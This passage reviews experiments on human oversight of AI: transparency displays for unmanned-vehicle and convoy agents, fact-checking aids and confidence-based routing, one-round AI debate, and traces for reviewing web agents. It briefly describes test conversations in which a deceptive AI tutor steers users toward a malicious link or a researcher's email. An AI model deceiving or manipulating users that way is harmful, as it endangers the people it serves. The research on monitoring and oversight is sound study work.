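In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while an agent recommended plans. The display showed the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, or the plan and reasoning with projected outcomes and uncertainty. With each added layer, participants accepted more of the right recommendations and rejected more of the wrong ones, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. The projections and uncertainty were added together, so either could have produced the last gain. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty did not raise operators' trust further.

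The fullest display had worse results in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The report describes two experiments, each with 60 people, mostly young adults recruited through a university. They supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and 6 wrong. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. A third saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the information.

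| | Suggestion only | Plus reason | Plus age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Experiment 1: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 1: seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Experiment 2: wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Experiment 2: right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
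| Experiment 2: seconds per decision | 10.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In the first experiment, showing the reason cut over-reliance by about two thirds, but also showing the age of the information reversed roughly 70% of that improvement. Both changes were significant. Across all 18 decisions, the loss was smaller and not significant, with the average number correct falling from 15.7 to 14.7.

Wright and colleagues conclude that the new information was ambiguous. An operator who reads that a bomb warning is four hours old may not know whether it still applies, and may leave the decision to the agent. Wright and colleagues also describe participants as overwhelmed at one point, but a few extra characters in a message are unlikely to cause overload.

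The workload results are more consistent with ambiguity than with overload. Overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which participants rate six aspects of workload, did not differ significantly between the three groups. People with the fullest display reported less time pressure than those who saw only the reason (45.8 against 61.8) and less frustration (34.0 against 48.5), though neither difference would remain significant after correcting for testing six scales. They also answered more questions about their surroundings correctly and trusted the agent more. They seem more likely to have stopped checking the agent's routes than to have struggled to keep up.

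In the second experiment, operators could also see possible hazards on the agent's proposed route, and its messages explained how it had weighed them. The three groups no longer differed significantly in over-reliance. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only 1.00 wrong suggestion on average, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment, but they rejected far more right ones. They made slightly fewer correct decisions overall, 13.2 instead of 14.1. Knowing more about the routes seems to have made people more willing to overrule the agent without making them better at judging when to do so. This comparison is between separate experiments, so differences between the participants could also have contributed.

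### Which pattern is more common

Mercado and colleagues' result is the more typical one. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Only two found higher workload with fuller displays. None found that people became less accurate at deciding whether to accept an agent's proposals, and several found that they became more accurate.

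The review excluded technical reports such as the one by Wright and colleagues, so it doesn't rule out the convoy result. Twelve of its 17 experiments used students or other lay people, and the smallest had only 10 participants. All 17 added layers cumulatively, as the income experiment did, so none tested an upper layer on its own.

Where information appears may matter as well as how much there is. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the added information included signs of automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, and operators reported less workload and responded faster. In the third, two separate displays showed what the automation was doing. Workload did not change, but operators detected fewer irregularities in the plant, perhaps because the displays drew their attention away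 from it. Unlike in the first two experiments, however, the automation ran the whole plant, so the layout may not be the cause.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested letting people choose how much they see, as a remedy for a crowded display. They found that people used automation more accurately with greater transparency, but that choosing the level themselves brought no improvement over a fixed setting.

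### Unusual apartments and a visible model

Showing how a model calculates its answer also adds information to a display. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Such a model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

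The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 Mechanical Turk workers to five groups. One group had no model, and the other four had one that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its calculation either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed. After 10 practice apartments, participants judged 12 more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

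The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. For example, a hypothetical model that adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot would price a 700-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1.6 million. Of that, $900,000 is for the bathrooms, although a buyer may hardly want two of them.

People who could see the two-feature calculation were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow the model significantly more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. As in the income experiment, understanding the model did not help people catch its mistakes. On the unusual apartments, seeing the calculation made people correct the model's errors less.

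Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then looked for the reason. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the US median, gave much the same results. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those who could see its calculation corrected its errors better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Among those who didn't get the note, participants who could see the calculation again made smaller corrections than those who couldn't, but this gap nearly disappeared among those who did.

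The researchers suggest that information overload made people overlook the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, a note about the apartment almost closed the gap, which supports the idea that people had overlooked them. The note should not have had that effect if the visible calculation had simply persuaded people to trust the model.

However, people can overlook something without being overloaded. The two-feature calculation is short and leaves out bedrooms, so it may have drawn attention away from the number that made the apartment odd. The remedy was also extra text, which probably would not have helped if the screen already held too much.

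In an analysis that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned in advance, people with the visible eight-feature model did worst at guessing its predictions, following it and estimating prices. This does not establish that visibility and having eight features make each other's effects worse, because people with both would also do worst if two separate harms added up.

### Four ways to measure load

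Nobody can observe cognitive load directly, so researchers measure things that should change with it.

| Measure | What researchers record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ratings of mental demand, effort, time pressure and so on, usually after the task | People may not notice their effort, or may forget it |
| Response time | Seconds per decision | A quick decision may be easy or careless |
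| Secondary task | Reactions to an unrelated signal during the main task | Slow reactions show that something is using attention, but not what |
| Eye tracking | How often and how long the eyes rest on one point, and pupil size | A long gaze may mean hard thinking or daydreaming, and pupils also respond to light |

These measures can conflict, as they did in the convoy experiment. Wright and colleagues treated quick acceptance of a wrong suggestion as a possible sign of complacency. People who saw the reason took 6.1 seconds to accept one, compared with 8.0 seconds for people who saw only the suggestion and 7.9 for those with the fullest display. By that measure, people who saw the reason looked the most complacent, even though they accepted the fewest wrong suggestions. Their eyes also rested longest on each point, which could mean they were thinking harder, but the eye-tracking differences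 were not significant and only 12 people in each group had complete data.

Accounts of results from a single questionnaire can conflict. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, a 2016 conference paper by the same researchers (Wright, Chen and colleagues), links increased effort to more complacent behaviour. The discussion in the 2017 report also describes effort ratings as rising with transparency, but the ratings in its results are 76.3 with the suggestion only, 71.3 with the reason and 72.3 with the fullest display.

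Eye tracking may be more useful for finding out why someone made a mistake. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* used eye movements to examine whether people accepted wrong suggestions out of complacency or because they had processed the information incorrectly, which the number of errors alone cannot show.

### Slower reactions with an AI assistant

A secondary task can detect mental workload that people do not report. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students each read six short pieces of Java code, three of them with access to the chatbot Gemini on a second screen. After each piece, the students took a four-question quiz without the chatbot. Their secondary task was to press a button as soon as they felt a small motor vibrate on their shoulder or arm, which happened every three to five seconds.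 The more attention students needed for reading the code and handling the chatbot, the slower their reactions to the vibration should be.

Students reacted to vibrations 11.2% more slowly in the AI condition. The gap was 12.7% during reading and 6.9% during the quiz, when the chatbot was unavailable. The overall figure excludes periods of typing, which can interfere with pressing a button. With those periods included, it was 13.5%. Students also missed slightly more vibrations with AI. Quiz scores were almost the same with AI (3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23), but many students scored close to full marks, which left little room for AI to help.

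Despite the paper's title, the students did not report less effort with AI. Neither their workload ratings nor their difficulty ratings changed significantly. White and colleagues conclude that the students failed to notice the extra load. That is plausible, but the questionnaire could easily have missed a modest increase. With 20 students rating six tasks, it produced at most 120 workload scores, while the analysis of reactions used 8,048 responses. Students also filled it in after the quiz, when the reading was no longer fresh in their minds.

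The 11.2% is a change in reaction time, so it doesn't mean workload rose by the same amount. It also covers everything involved in using a chatbot, including writing questions, switching screens, reading answers and comparing them with the code. The experiment did not compare one explanation with several, so it provides little evidence of how much load a second explanation would add.

### Whether overload caused the poorer decisions

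Overload means a task demands more than a person can handle, so their performance suffers. An experiment would need to find both a higher load and poorer decisions to show overload, and none of the main experiments here found both.

| Experiment | Did performance get worse? | Did measured load rise? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, unmanned vehicles | No, it improved | No |
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | Yes, when the age of the information was added to the reason | No |
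| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, apartments | Yes, on unusual apartments | Not measured |
| White and colleagues, code | No | Yes in reaction times, but not in ratings |

Overload is inferred from poorer decisions in the apartment study, and the workload results in the convoy study are evidence against it there. White and colleagues have the best evidence of extra load, but it did not lead to lower scores. Extra load can even be useful when it comes from checking the AI's answer.

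Load calculated from the display is an incomplete measure, because people may find two displays with the same score very different to use. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people one of six aids for answering questions about planning meals with diabetes, and calculated an "information load" for each aid. Questions generated by the AI had the highest load, 1.97, and did not significantly improve accuracy, which the researchers attribute to likely overload. Confidence levels and a chart of past performance both had a load of 0.60, but only the confidence levels significantly improved accuracy.

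A stronger test would measure reaction times on a secondary task and decision errors on the same cases, with and without the extra panel, while varying the time available. If overload is the cause, the panel should slow reactions and increase errors, and both effects should shrink when reviewers have more time. Designers need to know the cause to choose a remedy. Removing a panel would help overloaded reviewers, but the convoy operators might have needed only a clearer message, such as whether an old warning was still in force.

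## Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence in fact-checking

A fact-checking screen can show the AI's verdict, its reasoning, a confidence score and passages from outside sources. In the largest experiment on these aids, the most effective display left out the verdict. An earlier, smaller study suggested why showing a verdict and its explanation can reduce the benefit of good evidence.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online participants to judge 20 claims each. Half of the claims were true, and all were written to be hard to judge. The participants were split into five groups of 16, four of which covered every combination of two aids. One group saw only the claim, one also saw ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, one saw the claim with a short explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, and one saw the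 claim with both the paragraphs and the explanation. GPT-3.5 received the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | – |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Written explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Interaction contrast | −18 | +3 | – |

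The −18 is partly due to the 100% limit on accuracy. If the two effects had added up, accuracy with both aids would have been 105%, so even perfect scores would have given a contrast of −5. The published standard deviations imply a range of about −31 to −5 for this contrast. The range for the +3 is wider, about −19 to +25, because each participant saw only four or five wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues compared the groups in pairs and did not test the interaction. Their combined display also added citations linking the explanation to the passages, so it contained slightly more than the two aids.

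For people who already had the passages, the explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11 points when the AI was wrong. Neither change was significant. If these estimates are accurate, the explanation improves average accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, but reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors regardless of how often it is right.

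In 100 claims with 22 wrong verdicts, giving passages to people who already had the explanation would help them catch only about two more errors and add almost three hours of reading. The passages also changed how people caught errors. Participants who had only the explanation mostly noticed mistakes through contradictions in its text, while those with both aids mostly found them using the passages.

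### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

If reading evidence takes that long, it makes sense to ask which verdicts need a human check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied this question, together with the design of the display, in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

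The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Jain and colleagues had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. After discarding badly formatted attempts, Jain and colleagues took the most common verdict as final and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it as the confidence score. If 24 of 40 usable attempts called a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 60%. With only two possible verdicts, the score could not fall below 50%.

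This fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online participants who did their own web research were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when each sentence got the majority verdict of several people. But people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues therefore tried confidence-based routing, which accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the other cases to people. With a threshold of 62%, people received 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the majority of participants on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to:

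87.7 + 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 89.3%

The gain over the AI alone was significant. It is the product of how many cases go to people and how much better people do than the AI on those cases. The gain may be smaller on new material, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. However, other thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the result does not depend on one particular threshold.

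Routing avoids a common problem in human-AI teamwork. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. The DeepMind fact-checker was much more accurate than the participants over the whole set of sentences, but routing picked out a subset on which the participants were more accurate.

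The meta-analysis also found that showing an explanation or a confidence score made no significant difference on average. This average is weak evidence about particular combinations. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that the variables they had coded interact, such as explanations with the type of AI, but they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

### Ten displays for the same sentences

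Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences on which people had outperformed it. They divided online participants into ten groups averaging 72 people each. Everyone could do web research, so even the group without AI help was better equipped than the people in Si and colleagues' study who saw only a claim.

The AI's output had five parts that the researchers could show or hide:

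- search results, meaning the AI's queries and short extracts from the pages it found
- evidence, a numbered list of word-for-word quotations selected from those results
- reasoning, which listed the claims in the sentence and explained whether the evidence supported each one
- the verdict
- the confidence score, shown as a band and a percentage

The table compares each display against receiving no help on the 280 routed sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences. Every display with evidence also included the search results.

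| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | Lower, not significant |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | Lower, not significant |
| Verdict | Better | Lower, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
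| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Evidence with search results was the only display that significantly raised accuracy over all 280 sentences, bringing it to 73.3%. The paper gives two figures for the group without help: 69.3% in a caption and 67.3% repeatedly in the appendices. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because it matches the accuracies for right and wrong verdicts in the table. Evidence therefore raised accuracy by about 6 points, not 4.

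That gain is less certain than it looks, because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after correcting for the comparison of nine displays with the same baseline. The evidence display was significantly better than the verdict with confidence and the two opposing outputs, but not significantly better than any of the other displays. Even search results alone, at 68.7%, were not clearly worse. The selected quotations contained no information that was missing from the search results, so any benefit must have come from making the useful parts easier to find.

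A stronger reason to prefer evidence is that it did no visible harm when the AI was wrong. Showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict together raised accuracy by almost 15 points when the AI was right. But overall accuracy with this display was 69.8%, which implies that people using it were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% without help. Out of 100 routed sentences, they would judge about nine more correctly where the AI was right and six or seven fewer where it was wrong. People who saw only evidence and search results would judge about five more correctly where the AI was right and about one more where it was wrong.

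The best display therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If these effects stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy, the display with reasoning and a verdict would outperform the evidence display once the AI was right on more than about 74% of cases. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of those routed to people. A team that tested displays on all its cases could easily choose the one that does more harm on the cases people receive. Jain and colleagues make the same argument, and found that some fuller displays outperformed evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences, the AI's verdict alone was more accurate than people with any display.

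It is a little surprising that evidence did no harm, since the quotations on screen came from an attempt that had reached the final verdict. When that verdict was wrong, the AI could have picked quotations that favoured it. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. They sorted cases by whether the verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was sound, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the evidence is misleading.

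### Was the confidence score to blame?

Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when people saw a verdict with a confidence score, but not when they saw a verdict alone. This does not establish that adding the score increased over-reliance, because the researchers compared the two displays only with no help, not with each other.

Their published coefficients are precise enough to check. Each is the change in the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a right answer when the AI was wrong.

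| Display | Change in log-odds compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Between −0.34 and −0.17 |
| Evidence and reasoning | Between −0.34 and −0.17 |
| Verdict and confidence | −0.36 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | −0.77 |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | −0.64 |

Adding confidence to the verdict changed the result by between 0.01 and 0.18. If the groups were about equally precise, the standard error of that difference is about 0.18, so a direct test would not have been significant. The confidence score slightly reduced the loss for people who also had the evidence and reasoning. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the confidence score caused the loss.

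Adding evidence and reasoning to a verdict increased the loss by 0.43 to 0.60, more than twice the standard error. People resisted a wrong verdict less when they also saw evidence and reasoning for it.

Four of the groups also allow an estimate of the interaction between showing the verdict and showing the evidence and reasoning together. On the log-odds scale, the estimate is between −0.42 and −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.25. The combination may be more harmful than the sum of its parts, but the data also fit two modest harms that add up. If the harms only added up, accuracy when the verdict was wrong would fall from 61.5% to between 45% and 53%. It actually fell to about 43% to 45%, depending on the method of calculation. As in the bird experiment, a combined display can produce the worst over-reliance without any interaction between its components.

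The confidence score may also have been of little use after routing. All 280 sentences had scores between 50% and 62%, so people could no longer use the score to decide which verdicts to doubt. Scores this low were a reason to doubt every verdict, but people may not have seen 60% as a warning, just as some readers of the medical articles had not seen scores near 50% as one.

### Arguments for both verdicts

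A reviewer who sees arguments for both verdicts cannot simply follow the AI. To test this approach, Jain and colleagues showed reviewers two complete outputs side by side, one calling the sentence accurate and the other calling it inaccurate, without confidence scores. This design is a one-round version of AI debate, a proposal for human oversight in which AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges between them.

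Participants who saw the two arguments were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than those without help, though the difference was not significant. The arguments didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, and participants may have ignored them. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the AI to argue for an assigned side.

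People in Si and colleagues' fifth group, who saw both a supporting and a refuting explanation for each claim, clearly used these arguments. When GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation was wrong, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 35% for people who saw only that explanation. When the ordinary explanation was right, their accuracy was lower, at 73% compared with 87%. Both differences were significant.

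Participants most often said they chose the stronger argument, which works only if the true side is more convincing. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, GPT-3.5 argued equally fluently that he was third and that he was fifth. In about a quarter of their comments, participants said that both explanations had reached the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which was a useful clue that the side was weak. A better model might argue well for either side, and participants would then lose this clue.

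Retrieved passages alone protected people about as well as two-sided explanations. Accuracy with passages was 54% when the ordinary explanation was wrong and 79% when it was right. Two-sided explanations did not significantly improve on either figure.

### How much did evidence add to routing?

Jain and colleagues also measured how accurate the whole system would be if the people handling the routed sentences had evidence. They needed several ratings per sentence to take a majority vote, so they ran the evidence display again with 264 participants. On the 280 routed sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Combining the majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing sentences to people without help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

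The improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the evidence. The unaided ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the ratings with evidence came from a later wave open to everyone who had taken part before, so many participants in the later wave may have had practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the result.

Comparisons within a third wave are fairer because its groups worked at the same time and came from the same pool of more experienced people.

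| What people saw on the routed sentences | Overall accuracy, third wave |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Here evidence's advantage shrinks from 2 points to 0.2. With every display, routing still beat the AI alone, but most of the extra gain in the 91.3% figure may have come from practice.

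### Practised reviewers

The third wave averaged 471 participants per group. Individuals without help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 routed sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the second wave, when Jain and colleagues compared the ten displays. More experienced people working alone were therefore about as accurate as less experienced people with evidence, who were right 73.3% of the time.

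Evidence no longer made a significant difference to these participants. People who saw the fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the routed sentences, significantly less often than people without help (74.1%). In the second wave, people who saw this display had done slightly better than people without help.

This resembles the expertise reversal effect from research on teaching. Someone who has learned how to check a claim can find good sources without the AI's list, so the list saves them less work. A wrong verdict with a plausible argument can still mislead them, and they have more correct judgements that could be changed to wrong ones. A ceiling effect is a less likely explanation, since even the practised participants got about a quarter of the routed sentences wrong.

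But practice was not randomly assigned. Participants who came back may have been more skilled or more motivated from the start, and some had worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams. Participants could also join more than one group in the third wave, so some people in the unaided group may already have learned from the AI's way of working. To isolate the effect of practice, an experiment would have to train some new participants but not others, then test both groups with the same displays.

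Motivation may have a similar effect to skill. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among people without help, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the AI got wrong. Among people offered the bonus, evidence raised overall accuracy on the routed sentences from 68.9% to 72.4%, but the difference was not significant. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people offered the bonus still did significantly worse if they saw the verdict with evidence and reasoning than if they had no help.

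What people learn from practice probably depends on whether they find out about their mistakes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. For studies that showed explanations, the table compares the performance of people working with AI to that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

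| Studies with AI explanations | Difference from the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback on answers | −0.31 standard deviations | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback on answers | +0.30 standard deviations | −0.18 to +0.48 |

In studies without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. Perhaps explanations become useful once feedback lets people learn which kinds tend to accompany wrong answers. But no study varied feedback within a single experiment, so the comparison is only between studies. Only 24 of the 370 results combined explanations with feedback.

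The DeepMind participants received immediate feedback on an introductory quiz, but Jain and colleagues do not mention any feedback on the sentences themselves. Their third wave may therefore show what happens when people get better at checking facts without learning when to distrust the AI. Practice with feedback could change the result for the fullest display, which would be worth testing before an organisation removes verdicts from experienced reviewers' screens.

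### Routing beyond fact-checking

The gains from routing were much smaller in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026), which used a newer model and more kinds of task. The study took 1,886 items from nine existing test sets. The items included factual questions, long reading passages, expert-level science problems and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. More than 400 online participants and GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered them.

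Xu and colleagues excluded one set of short factual questions from the routing analysis because GPT-5-mini had answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left people almost nothing to fix. They used 40% of the remaining items to set the routing thresholds and measured the results on the other 952. This avoids a weakness of the DeepMind study, which used the same sentences to set thresholds and measure results.

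GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the 952 items, and the majority of participants were right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini. The study was far too small to distinguish this gain from chance. If the true gain is 0.4 points, a study of this size would detect it only 5.4% of the time, barely more often than it would find a significant result if there were no gain.

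People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect routing rule would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules achieved almost none of that possible gain because the AI's confidence did not reliably predict where people would do better. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, the participants' majority answer was right 35.2% of the time and the AI's answer 37.7%. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people were almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the routed sentences. Routing items to people when the AI's confidence is low helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on those items.

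The results for fact-finding were closer to those of the DeepMind study. Routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3% on FACTS Search, a test set of questions that require web research. Jain and colleagues found the same 1.6-point gain with unaided participants, although here it represents only three questions. The questions that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong were all simple enough to answer with a single search, such as which film produced by Catherine Deneuve is the oldest. The AI did better when an answer required several facts in sequence.

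Confidence was useless for routing on the three sets of possibly deceptive conversations. Xu and colleagues found that a right answer had a higher confidence score than a wrong one about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adjusting the scores cannot fix this, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong. A threshold that works well for checking facts could therefore fail without warning when an organisation applies it to signs of deception.

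### Showing the AI's two best answers

Xu and colleagues also tested whether AI help would make people more accurate on the items where the AI was least confident. One group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

| Low-confidence items | No help | Two answers shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
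| AI right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from items that the AI had already answered correctly. People improved on these items mainly by adopting the AI's suggestion, which doesn't help a system that could have used the AI's answer directly. The best routing rule reached 69.3% whether or not the two answers were on screen.

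Xu and colleagues describe this pattern as over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, participants adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of cases, but they were no less accurate on those items than people without help. Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as requiring a loss compared with unaided work, so by their definition there was none. The 12-point difference between the gains in the two rows is also uncertain. The gain was significant only when the AI was right, but the published intervals imply that the difference could be anywhere from about −2 to +26 points.

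Some participants seem to have settled on the first answer and dismissed the second, even when the second was right. Participants always saw explanations with the answers, so the study cannot show whether the explanations encouraged this or a list of answers alone would have had the same effect.

Another group helped with parts of a question instead. GPT-5-mini broke each item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person and then assembled a final answer. This worked fairly well for factual questions with several steps. On 20 low-confidence items of this kind, it was 55% accurate, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the AI. It failed on all 17 low-confidence items about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the conversation into ten questions about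 gardening, its apparent topic, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

People and AI caught different kinds of threats in these conversations. The deceptive tutors that most participants caught but GPT-5-mini missed usually used social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The cases that only the AI caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. Routing by the kind of threat might therefore work where routing by confidence did not, but the test included only 60 of these conversations, and Xu and colleagues noticed the pattern after seeing the answers.

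## Traces, summaries and evidence for reviewing AI agents

Reviewers in the fact-checking experiments judged one verdict at a time. Before it finishes, an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as opening web pages, running commands and editing files. Its reviewer has to judge the result and perhaps also the steps that led to it. Developers call the record of those steps a trace. The parts of a trace and the material around it can have quite different origins.

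| Part of the record | What produces it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before acting | What the agent intended to do |
| Reasoning | The agent, while working | The reasons it gave for its steps |
| Tool calls | Software that runs the agent and logs its actions | Which commands ran and what they returned |
| File changes | A comparison of files before and after | What is different now |
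| Summary | The agent, at the end | What the agent reports having done |
| Alerts | Fixed rules or a second AI system | Steps that may need the reviewer's attention |

A wrong assumption early in an agent's work can carry through to its final answer. Suppose a family asks an agent how much they would save with annual passes to an aquarium. If the agent can't find the child's ticket price and guesses it, the answer can be wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer could often have found the contradiction, but it might have been anywhere in the record.

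None of the studies with human participants in this section tested two aids both separately and together, so they can suggest that a combination matters but can't show whether its effect differs from the sum of the aids' separate effects.

### Three studies of one web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents.

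The first study used only the existing display, which showed the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question. These results reflect the work of the person and the agent together. The study had no second display against which to compare accuracy, time or confidence.

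In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had estimated the child's price. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the log. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two.

In the second study, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and showed each one beside the full trace:

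- a flowchart of the agent's main steps
- a short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots (the "citation" design)
- a specification, which listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Overall accuracy | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39.1% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 6.5 |
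| Citation | 52.2% | 83.3% | 62.9% | 6.5 |
| Specification | 65.2% | 100% | 77.1% | 8.7 |

Participants did best with the specification but also took longest with it. The study did not measure confidence, and the times include thinking aloud. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 15 of 23 judgements with the specification and 9 of 23 with the flowchart, and the gap could range from roughly −2 to +54 points. Participants also used each summary on different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

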